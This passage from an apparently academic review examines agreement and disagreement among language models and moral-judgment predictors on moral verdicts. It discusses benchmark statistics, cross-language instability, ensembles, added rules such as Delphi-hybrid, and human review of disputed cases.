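Fitzgerald's classifier is small enough to retrain with many random seeds, and his 188 factual edits could serve as the stress test. The existing classifier got 91 of these wrong. If equally accurate retrained versions confidently gave opposite verdicts on many of the edits, the original stories would not have been enough to determine which facts matter. If the versions mostly missed the same edits, the cause could be faulty labels or a shortcut that they all learn.

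## Where current language models agree and disagree on moral verdicts

Language models from different companies differ in training text, network design, preference data and the policies they are trained to follow when answering, as well as in random seed. If two such models have the same score on a moral benchmark but give opposite verdicts on other cases, the score does not determine the verdicts. However, unlike an experiment that varies only the seed, the comparison cannot show which of the developers' choices caused the disagreement, or whether that choice was arbitrary. For example, one company may have deliberately made its model cautious about medical ethics.

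Agreement between different companies' models is equally hard to trace to a cause, because their training data probably share much of the same web text, some of which discusses the dilemmas researchers use as tests.

### Five models on 100 scenarios

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, compared Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B on 100 scenarios. Madur wrote the scenarios, which include trolley problems, breaches of loyalty or purity, and policy questions such as gene editing. They cover only 70 cases, because ten cases appear in two wordings and another ten in three versions that describe the people involved differently. Each model judged every scenario three times, and the study used its majority verdict. The scenarios have no human labels, so the results measure how much the models disagree, not how often they are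 wrong.

The study's measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ.

Dₒ is the share of verdict pairs on the same scenario that differ. Dₑ is the share that would differ if someone shuffled all the verdicts at random across scenarios. Alpha is 1 when the models always agree and about 0 when they agree no more often than shuffled verdicts would.

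The five models' verdicts had an alpha of 0.781 (95% confidence interval 0.696 to 0.864). The models were unanimous on 79 of the 100 scenarios. On the other 21, an average of 5.4 of the ten pairs of models agreed. Over all the scenarios, about 90% of pairs agreed, while the alpha implies that about 56% would have agreed if the verdicts had been shuffled.

Madur calls the 79 scenarios "model-consensus" and the 21 "model-disputed", and reports an alpha of 1.00 for the first group and 0.08 for the second. As Madur points out, the first group's agreement is perfect by definition, because the scenarios were sorted by the models' own answers. The sorting also partly explains the low value for the disputed group. A scenario counts as disputed only if at least one model dissents, so at most six of the ten pairs of models can agree on it. Even if every disputed scenario had a single dissenter, alpha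 could hardly exceed 0.2. An average of 5.4 agreeing pairs corresponds to about 15 disputed scenarios in which four of the five models agreed and six with a three-to-two split.

The scenarios in each group are more informative than the groups' alphas. The disputed ones include pushing someone off a footbridge to stop a trolley, harmless breaches of taboo, torture to find a bomb, and autonomous weapons, all of which people argue about too. The unanimous ones include the standard trolley problem, in which all five models permitted diverting the trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five. Textbooks and websites have discussed that case for decades, and Madur acknowledges that the models may have memorised the usual answer, so unanimity on famous cases is weak evidence that the models would agree on unfamiliar ones.

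### Shared rankings and different thresholds

A larger experiment in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) also found substantial agreement. It used graded answers, from −1 to +1, to rank 18 dilemmas for each of ten frontier models (the most capable available), and the rankings were broadly similar. Where a model departed from the common ranking, it did so consistently across different forms of the question, which suggests a stable difference in moral standards rather than random variation. The experiment ran the ten models in 23 configurations, which differed mainly in the amount of reasoning. Of these, 21 used Claude or GPT models, so much of the agreement is between models from the same developer.

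Two models can also give different verdicts when they rank the 18 dilemmas identically. If one condemns the worst six acts and the other condemns the worst ten, they disagree on four dilemmas. This disagreement is milder than the one between a rule against harm and a rule against rule-breaking. The harm rule ranks a harmful but permitted act as worse than a harmless violation, and the rule against rule-breaking reverses that order, so changing the threshold could not reconcile them.

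Agreement was lower on everyday conflicts. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared four models' verdicts on Reddit posts, Qwen2.5 agreed least with the others. Its Cohen's kappa with them, which measures agreement between two judges corrected for chance, ranged from 0.322 to 0.435. In Madur's study, kappa between Claude and GPT-5.5 was about 0.84. The Reddit study used older models, real-life cases, and five possible verdicts instead of two. Any of these differences could explain the gap, so an alpha of 0.781 on mostly textbook dilemmas does not establish how much models agree in general.

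### What longer reasoning changed

Madur also ran the five models, with the same weights, in reasoning mode, in which a model generates intermediate text before its answer. Overall agreement hardly changed, with an alpha of 0.789. On the 21 disputed scenarios, the average number of agreeing pairs rose from 5.4 to 6.7. Agreement increased on ten of them, fell on four and stayed the same on seven. Four of the 79 consensus scenarios lost their unanimity, each because of a different model, and alpha on the consensus scenarios fell from 1.00 to 0.95.

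Chance alone would shift agreement somewhat in both directions. Madur sorted the scenarios by the answers the models gave without reasoning, so agreement in the consensus group could only stay the same or fall. In the disputed group, some dissent may have come from verdicts that vary from run to run, and a second attempt without reasoning might also have removed it. The models' verdicts did vary between runs, on up to seven of the 100 scenarios for a given model and mode. Repeating the test without reasoning would show how much of the rise from 5.4 to 6.7 is due to reasoning.

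The statistical support for an effect is also modest. The rise has a p-value of 0.026, which would not remain significant after correction for the study's roughly 20 comparisons. Alpha for the disputed group rose from 0.08 to 0.23, but the confidence interval for the change runs from −0.05 to 0.36.

With reasoning mode on, Claude generated an average of 33 tokens of reasoning per answer and Qwen generated 2,639. Turning the mode on changed 1% of verdicts for Claude and Gemini, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek and 9% for Qwen.

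### Models with nearly equal scores

Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) found almost the same score for several models in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, although they did not set out to compare equally accurate models. They selected 500 items from ETHICS, 100 from each part, leaving out those that a reader could settle from plain facts or single words. Three annotators from a pool of five judged each item, and the majority verdict became its label. GaMS models are versions of Google's open Gemma models adapted for Slovene, although all the items were in English. The figures are the percentages of items on which a model matched the label.

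| Model | All | Commonsense | Deontology | Justice | Utilitarianism | Virtue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.9 | 91.0 | 93.9 | 82.0 | 91.9 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.7 | 94.0 | 88.8 | 88.0 | 87.9 | 85.0 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 88.3 | 93.0 | 87.8 | 85.0 | 91.9 | 84.0 |
| Gemma 27B | 85.9 | 92.0 | 88.8 | 73.0 | 87.9 | 88.0 |
| GaMS 27B | 80.0 | 88.0 | 73.5 | 73.0 | 78.8 | 86.9 |
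| GaMS 12B | 79.9 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 76.0 | 77.8 | 85.0 |
| Gemma 12B | 78.5 | 91.0 | 81.6 | 81.0 | 50.5 | 88.0 |

The top three models are within 0.6 points of one another, and any two of them gave the same verdict on an average of 91.2% of the items. Each has an error rate of about 11.4%, so two models would have disagreed on about 20% of the items if their errors were independent, and on as many as 23% if their errors never overlapped. They disagreed on only 8.8%, which means that both missed the label on about 7% of the items. Roughly 60% of one model's errors were therefore shared with the other.

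This is strong evidence of convergence, because the models share mistakes as well as correct answers. Some of those mistakes may reflect the annotators' standards. All five of Machidon and colleagues' annotators had a broadly Central European background, and a different group might have agreed with the models on some items. Two annotators agreed on 88.1% of verdicts on average, less often than two of the top models did.

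Similar total scores can hide disagreement, as the smaller models show. GaMS 12B and Gemma 12B are only 1.4 points apart overall, but in the utilitarian part GaMS 12B matched 77.8% of the labels and Gemma 12B matched 50.5%. Because both models answered the same yes/no items, this 27-point gap means they gave different verdicts on at least 27% of them. Summing these minimum differences over the five parts shows that the models disagreed on at least 9% of all items, and possibly on up to 42%. However, Gemma 12B's score on the utilitarian part is no better than guessing. It may have failed to compare the two options, perhaps because of the format, in which case its verdicts there do not reflect a different moral rule.

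All 500 items come from ETHICS, so the 8.8% divergence between the top models is a rate for familiar cases. The same models could diverge much more often on out-of-distribution cases.

### The same verdict for different reasons

Machidon and colleagues also asked the annotators and the models for reasons. In one deontology item, someone asks, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" The reply is "No because I stole this car." All three annotators and every model rejected this excuse. Two annotators classified it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model chose "morally wrong" as the main reason.

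These reasons suggest two different rules. A relevance rule rejects an excuse that has no bearing on the duty. A wrongdoing rule rejects an excuse that admits to doing something wrong. Both reject the original excuse, but small edits separate them:

| Excuse for not paying cash | Relevance rule | Wrongdoing rule |
|---|---|---|
| I stole this car. | unreasonable | unreasonable |
| I borrowed this car. | unreasonable | reasonable |
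| I stole this car, and its electronic toll pass still works. | reasonable | unreasonable |

Another item casts doubt on whether the models follow the wrongdoing rule. Someone is asked whether they are supposed to walk the dog soon and replies that they walked him yesterday. The annotators again classified the excuse as irrelevant, and several models again chose "morally wrong", although the speaker admits to no wrongdoing. The models may have applied the label to neglecting the dog. If they treated the toll booth item the same way, "morally wrong" meant that failing to pay is wrong, which is closer to the annotators' view. The disagreement would then be partly about what the answer options mean. Testing the models on the edited excuses would help settle this.

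Annotators and models often gave different answers on the deontology items. Annotators chose "irrelevant" most often, at 37.9%, whereas the top three models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time. The gap was smaller on a separate question about which moral principles applied. Machidon and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of principles that two judges both chose by the number that either chose. For commonsense items, the average overlap was 0.42 between two annotators, 0.35 between an annotator and a model, and 0.69 between two of the top models. Annotators thus agreed with models on principles almost as much as they agreed with each other. The top models agreed with one another far more, so they converged on principles as well as verdicts.

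Different reasons sometimes lead to different verdicts. In one example, a truck seller claims to deserve good publicity from a customer "because I sold him a nice truck." All three annotators found this reasonable, but the top three models and both Gemma models did not. Machidon and colleagues suggest that the models require a more formal entitlement, whereas the annotators accept a favour in return for a good sale.

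Machidon and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated reason may not be what produced its verdict. In Madur's study, each model also labeled its answers with the ethical theory behind them. Gemini labeled about 59% of its answers utilitarian, while GPT-5.5's most common label was deontology, at 41% to 45%. Turning on reasoning mode changed the theory for 9% to 19% of scenarios, depending on the model, and changed the verdict less often for every model. Since the main ethical theories agree on many cases, two models could give different labels and still reach the same verdicts. The labels may also have little connection with how either model reaches its answers.

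In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) found evidence of wider differences by giving models a survey based on moral foundations theory. This psychological theory traces moral judgments to several separate concerns, such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The models differed from one another and from a nationally representative sample of people in the concerns they relied on, and these differences grew as the models became more capable. In contrast, Machidon and colleagues found that the most capable models gave more similar reasons than the open ones did.

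The two results are compatible because models can weigh moral concerns differently and still reach the same verdict. A survey of this kind can show that one model gives loyalty more weight than another does. That difference does not affect the verdict when every concern favours the same answer, as is often the case in ETHICS, but it can when loyalty and fairness conflict. Kirgis's finding is therefore a reason to expect more divergence on such cases, even between models with high benchmark scores. The study does not measure that divergence, because it compares survey responses rather than verdicts on the same cases.

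### When people disagree

For cases on which people disagree, a single correct label is a poor standard of comparison. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, instead compared models with the whole range of human verdicts. Their Moral Dilemma Dataset contains 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva used, with 51,776 judgments from commenters, or about 32 per dilemma. The researchers asked each model for a verdict as many times as there were human judgments, then calculated the gap

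Δ = |p_human − p_model|,

where p is the share of verdicts that call the behaviour acceptable.

The average gap was 0.25 for GPT models and 0.28 for Claude models. The gap was small where at least 90% of commenters agreed and grew as consensus fell, reaching about 0.34 for the GPT models on nearly even splits. In those cases, the models often gave the same verdict almost every time. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) report in the preprint of *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* that this verdict was usually "acceptable".

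For any model that gives a settled answer, the gap must grow somewhat as agreement among commenters falls. Suppose a model always gives the majority verdict. If 95% of commenters agree, its gap is 0.05, and if only 55% agree, its gap is 0.45. Its average gap would be about 0.25, the same as that of the GPT models, if consensus levels were evenly spread, which is roughly what Russo and colleagues describe. A gap of this size therefore shows that the model's repeated answers are a poor guide to how many people disagree, but not that the model misjudges what most people think.

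When commenters split evenly on a dilemma, two models that each give a firm verdict may contradict each other, and each will then match half of the commenters. If both models default to "acceptable", they will agree, and a user who consults both may wrongly conclude that the case is clear.

The comparison with people has its own weakness, because commenters judged the original posts, while the models judged versions that GPT-4o-mini had retold to remove signs of the forum. Readers of the two versions answered questions about the content equally well. But retelling a post can flip a model's verdict, and some commenters might also have changed their verdicts if they had read the retold version, so part of the gap between models and commenters may come from the rewriting. The models are also old by 2026 standards (the GPT group includes GPT-4o-mini, o1 and o3-mini), and the commenters come from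 one English-speaking forum.

Russo and colleagues also sorted the values mentioned in the explanations into 60 types. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for people and models, but the top ten accounted for 81.6% of the models' mentions and 35.2% of people's. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Some difference is expected, because dozens of people with separate experiences wrote the human explanations, while a single model may have produced all of its own. The result still matters for the convergence between models, because explanations that draw on a few common values are more likely to resemble each other.

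### One model in several languages

A single model can also give different verdicts on the same scenario in different languages. In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025, revised 2026), Farid, Lin and colleagues tested 13 open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They translated ETHICS and a small set of scenarios about breaking rules from English, and a third dataset from Chinese. Translating a scenario, like rewording it, should not change the verdict. Because the weights stay the same, these comparisons show how unstable one predictor is, not how much predictors differ from each other.

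On the datasets originally in English, the models' verdicts in English differed from those in Spanish for 18% of cases, from those in Russian for 20%, and from those in Chinese for 21%. These rates are roughly twice the 8.8% divergence among the top three models in Machidon and colleagues' study, but they cover much smaller models and a wider range of cases. Some of the differences may also be ordinary variation between runs.

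A model's verdicts may vary by language because it applies the moral standards of each language's speakers. Farid and colleagues tested this with UNIMORAL, a dataset whose scenarios and labels come separately from speakers of each language. If the models adapted to local standards, they should do about equally well in all six languages. Their weighted F1 scores were 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. For each of the two possible verdicts, F1 combines the share of the model's uses of that verdict that are right with the share of cases with that label that it finds. Weighted F1 averages the two results. If the labels were evenly divided, a model that always gave the same answer would score 0.33.

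The Hindi score suggests that the models largely failed at the task in that language. Larger versions of Qwen3.5 also improved most in Arabic and Hindi, as one would expect if weak language skills caused many of the errors. Larger versions of Gemma 4 did not improve consistently, so size alone does not solve the problem. The Chinese dataset provides little evidence either way, since the best score in any language was 0.51.

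Translation errors could also explain some of the differences on the other datasets. Farid and colleagues found that translations of the same scenario had similar numerical representations. Comparing these representations can detect a badly wrong translation, but it could miss a small change of meaning that reverses a moral verdict.

The models' explanations varied less across languages than their verdicts did. Farid and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B to identify the ethical theories in explanations from Qwen3.5-27B. Utilitarianism was the strongest influence in five of the six languages, and deontology in Hindi. The prompts contributed to this similarity because, for some parts of ETHICS, they named the theory that the model should apply.

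In one translated item, a person has stopped exercising with a trainer because the trainer is taking a break after overworking. ETHICS labels this explanation reasonable. The verdicts of the model Farid and colleagues use as an example matched the label in Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish but not in Arabic, and the model gave no usable answer in Hindi. Its Arabic explanation was that the trainer could no longer train effectively, so continuing with her would be pointless. This would be a good reason to stop, yet the model called stopping unreasonable. Its Russian explanation also mentioned the trainer's ineffectiveness but reached the opposite verdict. The Arabic verdict more likely came from a confused reading of the question than from a different moral standard.

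## Whether more data, ensembles or added rules remove the ambiguity

When equally accurate predictors disagree, a developer can collect more labels, combine the predictors, add explicit moral rules or pass the disputed cases to people. Each of these narrows the range of possible verdicts, but how much depends mostly on whether anyone has judged the cases on which the predictors disagree.

### More cases of the same kind

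A rule against breaking any promise and a rule against breaking a promise only when the promisee is worse off give the same verdict whenever the promisee is alive and loses something. Ten thousand more stories of that kind would therefore not distinguish the two rules, but one labelled story about breaking a promise to a dead man would.

Adding familiar cases to the training data helps rule out predictors that get such cases wrong. Very accurate predictors can disagree on few cases from the training source. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern for medical models, where increases in capacity that improved accuracy also reduced conflicting predictions. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) examines when models trained on independent samples from one distribution agree on most inputs. Such models can still disagree on rare inputs.

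A larger sample may contain a few cases on which the rules disagree, but those cases have little effect on accuracy. If the rules disagree on one story in 10,000, a million stories contain about 100 such cases. A predictor that gets all 100 wrong loses only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy, so it remains in the Rashomon set for any realistic tolerance.

### Training predictors to disagree

Researchers can deliberately look for cases on which equally well-fitting models disagree. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, illustrate the idea with photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier of animals and a classifier of backgrounds both fit these photographs perfectly, but the label of a single cow in a desert shows which one is wanted.

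Their method trains one network with several output layers, or heads, each of which gives its own prediction. The training loss has three parts:

- The first is the usual loss on labelled cases, which keeps every head accurate.
- The second is the mutual information between the heads' predictions on new, unlabelled cases. This measures how much one head's prediction reveals about another's, and training pushes it towards zero. Simply rewarding opposite predictions would not work as well, because a head could reverse another's answer on every new case while relying on the same features.
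- The third, which is optional, keeps the overall share of each label near a chosen value, so that a head cannot satisfy the second part by giving every new case the same label.

The researchers then rank the unlabelled cases by how far the heads' predictions differ, ask people to label the most disputed ones, and keep the head that matches the most labels. Lee and colleagues usually used two heads and 16 labels. In experiments where a misleading feature predicted every training label, their method did better with four new labels than two fine-tuning methods did with 128. It needs so few because the labels are used only to choose between finished predictors. Choosing disputed cases also matters, because if 2% of new stories separate two moral rules, 16 stories picked at random will include none of them 72% of the time.

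The method can only find disputes that occur in the unlabelled cases, so a promise to a dead man will not come up unless somebody has written about one. For a moral judgment predictor, the millions of queries people sent to the Delphi demo would be a better source of such cases than more stories from the Norm Bank.

The penalty that Teney and colleagues use to make models rely on different features compares the models' input gradients. A model's input gradient is the direction in which a small change to the input raises its output fastest. For two models f and g, the penalty is

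cos²(∇f(x), ∇g(x)),

which is zero when the two gradients are at right angles. A second penalty keeps the gradients close to the ways in which natural images vary. Without it, each model could meet the first condition by relying on a few isolated pixels.

One test of the new method used collages of four small pictures, each of which was enough to predict the label during training. In each of four test conditions, only one picture, a different one each time, predicted the label. An ordinarily trained model relied on the handwritten digit, the easiest of the four, and scored 99.8% when the digit was the useful picture but about 50% otherwise, an average of 62.5%. With the new method, followed by fine-tuning and combining models, the best models for the four conditions averaged 85.4%. Models trained directly on the test conditions averaged 85.5%. On a harder task, detecting tumours in tissue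 images from hospitals absent from the training data, the method raised accuracy from 68.4% to 82.5%.

Reaching these scores requires knowing which model to pick. Accuracy on the original hospitals did not predict which model would do best on the new ones, and the best model for one set of new hospitals was typically not the best for another. However, a small labelled sample of the test images was enough to choose a model. Teney and colleagues set aside 1% of the images, fewer than 1,000, and the models' accuracy on this sample had a correlation of 0.9987 with their accuracy on the test set.

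Jiang and colleagues also collected labels for unusual cases, chosen mainly by topic rather than by disagreement between predictors. They took 78,131 queries from the Delphi demo, many of them about gender, race or other social identities, and had at least three annotators check Delphi's answer to each. They then trained a new version, Delphi+, on the corrected answers as well as the Norm Bank. Delphi had rejected 1.3% of the 8,094 human rights statements, and Delphi+ rejected 0.7%. With "should" in the wording, the rate fell from 0.2% to 0.1%. The annotators saw Delphi's answer before giving their own, which may have made them more willing to accept it. The experiment shows that well-chosen labels can reduce errors, but Jiang and colleagues did not test whether retrained copies of Delphi+ would agree with one another.

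### When annotators split on the disputed cases

Annotators can settle whether a photograph shows a cow, but they may disagree about moral cases that separate two plausible rules, because people often argue about such cases.

Suppose 70% of people consistently follow the harm rule and 30% the rule-breaking rule. If five randomly chosen people label each disputed story, the majority will follow the harm rule on 84% of the stories. With enough stories, the harm predictor will fit the majority labels better, and it is the right choice for predicting the majority verdict. But these labels look like the harm rule with 16% noise, even though everyone answered consistently. Researchers can detect the division if they record who gave each label. They could then train a separate predictor for each group, and any remaining divergence between the predictors would reflect a known difference between people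 instead of an arbitrary choice in training.

A nearly even split gives less guidance. If each label has a 55% chance of favouring the harm rule, the majority of 15 independent labels will favour it only about 65% of the time. At 50%, no number of labels gives a reason to prefer either predictor.

ETHICS leaves out most cases of this kind, so a predictor's verdicts on them are unconstrained. Jiang and colleagues kept such cases in a later test built from difficult demo queries. They used the majority verdict of five annotators as the correct label and reported results separately for unanimous and split cases. They argue that accuracy is a solid basis for judging which model best reflects average human judgment. That is reasonable for a predictor of averages, but when the annotators split three to two, accuracy gives full credit to a verdict that two of them rejected.

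### Averaging several predictors

An ensemble combines the outputs of M predictors, most simply by averaging them:

f̄(x) = (1/M) Σₘ fₘ(x).

Averaging several predictors reduces the influence of any one random seed. Suppose a pipeline returns the harm rule in 60% of runs and the rule-breaking rule in 40%, and each predictor is confident. On a harmless violation, two single predictors will give different verdicts 48% of the time, and two ensembles of five will do so 43% of the time. With 101 predictors in each ensemble, the rate falls to about 4%. Large ensembles are stable, but their verdicts follow the rule that the pipeline returns more often. The network's design could be why that rule is more common, and its frequency does not show which rule people would apply.

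Ensembles can also penalise disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues combined five reward models by taking their mean score, their median, or the mean minus the standard deviation. The choice can change which response wins, as in this invented example:

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Median | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2, −3 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| B | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

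A ranks higher by the mean and the median, but B ranks higher by the penalised score because one model rated A very low. In the experiments, the differences between these methods were generally small.

Reward models with different pretraining seeds diverged more than those that shared one, and they also made better ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues used each ensemble to pick the best of several summaries, then compared its choice with a summary from the unaided language model. The chosen summary won 90% of the time when the ensemble's members differed in pretraining seed and 87.3% when they differed only in fine-tuning seed. A single reward model's choice won 85.3% of the time on average. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it might have shared some of their errors. Ensembles also beat single models when a separate language model was the judge. Under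 that judge, varying the pretraining seed again gave better results for summaries, but there was no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble for assistant replies.

Ensembles did not correct errors that all their members shared. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a language model to produce replies that an ensemble scored highly, the share of replies formatted as lists rose to roughly 50%. In the human preference data, lists made up about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies, so people had not favored them. Summaries from models trained for quality doubled in length and copied more from the source, while those from models trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers. The ensemble members all scored these changes as improvements, so penalizing disagreement between them had little effect. Ensembles often estimate uncertainty well near the boundary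 between two answers, but far from the training data their members can all extend the same mistaken pattern.

Ordinary ensembles also failed on Teney and colleagues' collages. If every model relies on the digit, averaging their predictions cannot bring in information from the other three pictures. Similarly, an ensemble of moral judgment predictors that all treat "for the greater good" as a sign of approval would rate an atrocity described in those words as acceptable.

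### Editing predictors until they agree

Haghighat and colleagues reduce disagreement by correcting the predictors. Their pairwise method finds the two predictors that differ most on a labelled validation set, selects the cases on which one gives clearly higher probabilities than the other, and checks which fits the labels worse on those cases. It then moves that predictor's outputs towards the labels and the group average, and applies the same correction to new cases on which the pair differs in the same direction. Repeating these steps reduced disagreement, often to near zero, while accuracy stayed competitive.

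Two predictors can share a bias without disagreeing, so a second method, local patching, compares each predictor's outputs on similar validation cases with their labels. If most of the errors on these cases are in the same direction, the method shifts the predictor's output, unless this would increase the error on them.

Both methods need relevant labels. If the validation set contains no harmless violations, it provides no direct evidence about which predictor needs correcting on those cases. If it contains some but their labels split evenly, both predictors fit them equally well. Making the predictors agree would then hide the ambiguity without resolving it.

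Outlier correction, a third method in the same paper, is riskier for moral judgment. It finds labels that contradict the predictors' average when that average is confident, reverses them in the training set and replaces them with the average in the validation set. This makes sense when such labels are usually mistakes. But if all the predictors rated "mass genocide for greater good" acceptable with high confidence, the method would treat the human label "wrong" as the outlier and remove the evidence of their error.

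### Adding moral rules to Delphi

Explicit rules can cover cases that the data leave out. Jiang and colleagues tried this in Delphi-hybrid, a system that draws on ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, including "do not kill". They chose Gert's list to show that the approach is feasible, without endorsing his theory.

The system first gathers several verdicts on an event. Delphi judges the whole event, paraphrases of it, and parts such as "mass genocide" and "achieve a greater good". Another language model infers likely motives and consequences, and keywords in these inferences trigger the rules. The system then marks pairs of verdicts that contradict each other and chooses which verdicts to keep by maximising

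Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ, where xᵢⱼ ≤ 2 − xᵢ − xⱼ.

Here xᵢ is 1 if the system keeps verdict i and 0 otherwise. For each contradictory pair of verdicts i and j, xᵢⱼ can be 1 only if the system keeps at most one of them. The weight wᵢ is 3 for Delphi's verdict on the event or a paraphrase of it, and 1 for a verdict on part of the event or from a rule. The system answers with the majority of the verdicts it keeps.

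Suppose four rule verdicts contradict Delphi's verdict on an event and there are no other conflicts. Keeping Delphi's verdict gives a total of 7, while keeping the rule verdicts instead gives 8, so Delphi's verdict is dropped. With two rule verdicts, the totals are 5 and 4, so Delphi's verdict stays.

Delphi-hybrid correctly rejects "mass genocide for greater good". Its accuracy was 3.7% higher than Delphi's on the difficult demo queries and 2.0% lower on a sample from the Norm Bank. Developers can see which verdicts conflicted and change a rule, which they cannot do with Delphi alone. However, the experiment compared one hybrid with one Delphi, so it did not measure whether rules make retrained predictors agree more often.

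### Who interprets the rules

The principle "Do not kill" does not specify how many votes it should have against Delphi, or when saving a life justifies killing. Jiang and colleagues implemented each principle in several ways, so one principle could supply several verdicts, and they chose the weights based on results on development data. One of their rules returns a neutral verdict when an event suggests protecting life more strongly than killing. Other programmers could implement the same ten principles and get different verdicts.

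Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, argue that this difficulty affects every rule. Drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, they hold that no rule can contain the criteria for its own application. "Do not harm other human beings" leaves open what counts as harm, and new technologies create kinds of harm that the rule's writers did not foresee. Defining harm would add another rule that also needs interpretation. They think people interpret rules in light of values that the rules do not state, and they propose teaching machines partly through examples instead of stated rules. But the predictors already learned from examples, and those examples fit several rules equally well.

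The objection is strong against the hope that a list of principles could remove all ambiguity, but weaker against using a rule to settle a particular dispute. Anyone who already knows what a promise is can use the rule "Breaking a promise is wrong even if the promisee has died" to choose between the two promise rules. Whether a vague assurance counts as a promise is still uncertain, but that is a smaller uncertainty. The rule is useful because its interpreters agree in most cases about what counts as a promise.

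When a trained model interprets an added rule, researchers need to test whether other models interpret it the same way. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a language model reads a story, picks out two competing duties and translates them into logical statements, which a program checks for consistency. The program applies the logic exactly, but the meaning of the statements depends on the language model's translation. Two models could translate the same duty differently, and both translations could pass the check.

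### Passing disputed cases to people

A predictor can also give no verdict on some cases. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes such systems by the share of cases they decide (coverage) and their error rate on those cases. A simple version compares two predictors' verdicts and passes a case to people whenever the verdicts differ.

With the harm and rule-breaking rules, this would send people the scenarios on which the two rules give different verdicts, which make up 2% of the original set and 50% of the new one. People would therefore review more cases when the scenarios become less familiar, even if nobody has noticed the change. The developer's arbitrary choice of seed would also no longer decide disputed cases.

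Based on the results for current language models in Machidon and colleagues' study, a system that deferred whenever any two of the top three models disagreed would decide 91.2% of the items, with an error rate of about 7.7% on those, compared with 11.4% for one model alone. All three models would give the same wrong answer in each of the remaining errors.

Banerjee and colleagues use a more sensitive test, which combines the ensemble's margin (how clearly it favours one answer) with how much each member's output varies under small changes to its internal representation of the input. The test can flag cases where all members agree but their agreement is fragile. In experiments on language and tabular data, ensembles let through substantially fewer errors than a single model and sent moderately more cases for review. Fairly small ensembles did nearly as well as much larger ones. The test still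 misses confident, stable mistakes that all members share.

The framework also assumes that the reviewer gives the correct label. When people disagree on a moral question, the answer from a single reviewer may depend on who was chosen, which can be as arbitrary as the choice of a random seed. A panel could instead report how its members voted, or a public body could decide which standard to apply.

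*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) found that disagreement between models can be far less severe than worst-case analysis suggests, and argues that where models disagree can help determine the remedy. If most disagreements between moral judgment predictors concern harmless violations, people could settle many of them at once by deciding how to treat that kind of act. If the disagreements have nothing in common, people may have to review them one by one.

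Asking a language model whether it is sure is not a good substitute for comparing predictors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* cites research that found strong models to be poor at abstaining from unanswerable questions and their stated confidence to be unreliable. To find unanimous errors, people also have to review cases on which the predictors agree. If 7.7% of those verdicts were wrong, a random sample of 100 would contain about eight errors. The sample would also have to include unfamiliar cases.

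## Whether divergence shows that no determinate moral concept was learned

Suppose two predictors fit the same labelled stories but follow different promise rules. When a man breaks a promise to a friend who has since died, the one that condemns every broken promise answers "wrong", and the one that condemns only those that leave the promisee worse off answers "okay". It is tempting to conclude that neither has learned what wrongness is. The argument behind that thought supports only a weaker conclusion:

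1. The two predictors fit people's moral judgments equally well.
2. They give opposite verdicts on a new case.
3. All who have the same determinate moral concept, and apply it correctly to that case, give the same verdict.
4. So at least one of the predictors lacks the concept or misapplies it.

The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3 alone. Premise 1 matters because it means held-out accuracy can't show which predictor is at fault.

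When two predictors fit the same judgments but diverge on new cases, one of them may still have the concept. Similarly, if two clocks agreed all morning and now show different times, at least one is wrong, but the other may be right. Concluding that both predictors lack the concept requires assuming that fitting the judgments is all there is to having it, so that either both have it or both lack it. That assumption is implausible, because having a concept also involves applying it to new cases, where the two predictors differ.

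A more careful objection is that a predictor may have learned the right rule only because of a lucky random seed. But a child can also learn a concept by luck, if a teacher happens to mention the crucial example. Luck mainly undermines confidence in the pipeline, since the developer has no reason to expect the next run to produce the same rule.

With more predictors, the argument also sets a minimum on how many lack the concept or misapply it. If 15 of 25 retrained predictors answer "wrong" and ten answer "okay", that minimum is ten. Predictors that are right about every case in a set must all give the same verdicts, so there can be no more of them than the largest group that agrees on every case. Ten cases allow 1,024 patterns of verdicts, so all 25 predictors could have different patterns, in which case at most one could be right about all ten.

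### Three questions about a trained predictor

Claims about what a predictor has learned often run together three questions.

- Does the predictor compute a definite function? It does if its weights are fixed and so is its decoding rule, the rule that turns output probabilities into an answer. Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, define a language model in this way and count the sampling procedure as part of it. If the decoding rule picks answers at random according to their probabilities, the function from scenarios to probabilities is still definite.
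- Do the data and the pipeline fix which function training returns? The seed experiments bear on this question. McCoy and colleagues' runs, for example, had nearly equal accuracy but treated swapped sentences very differently, so their pipeline did not fix the function.
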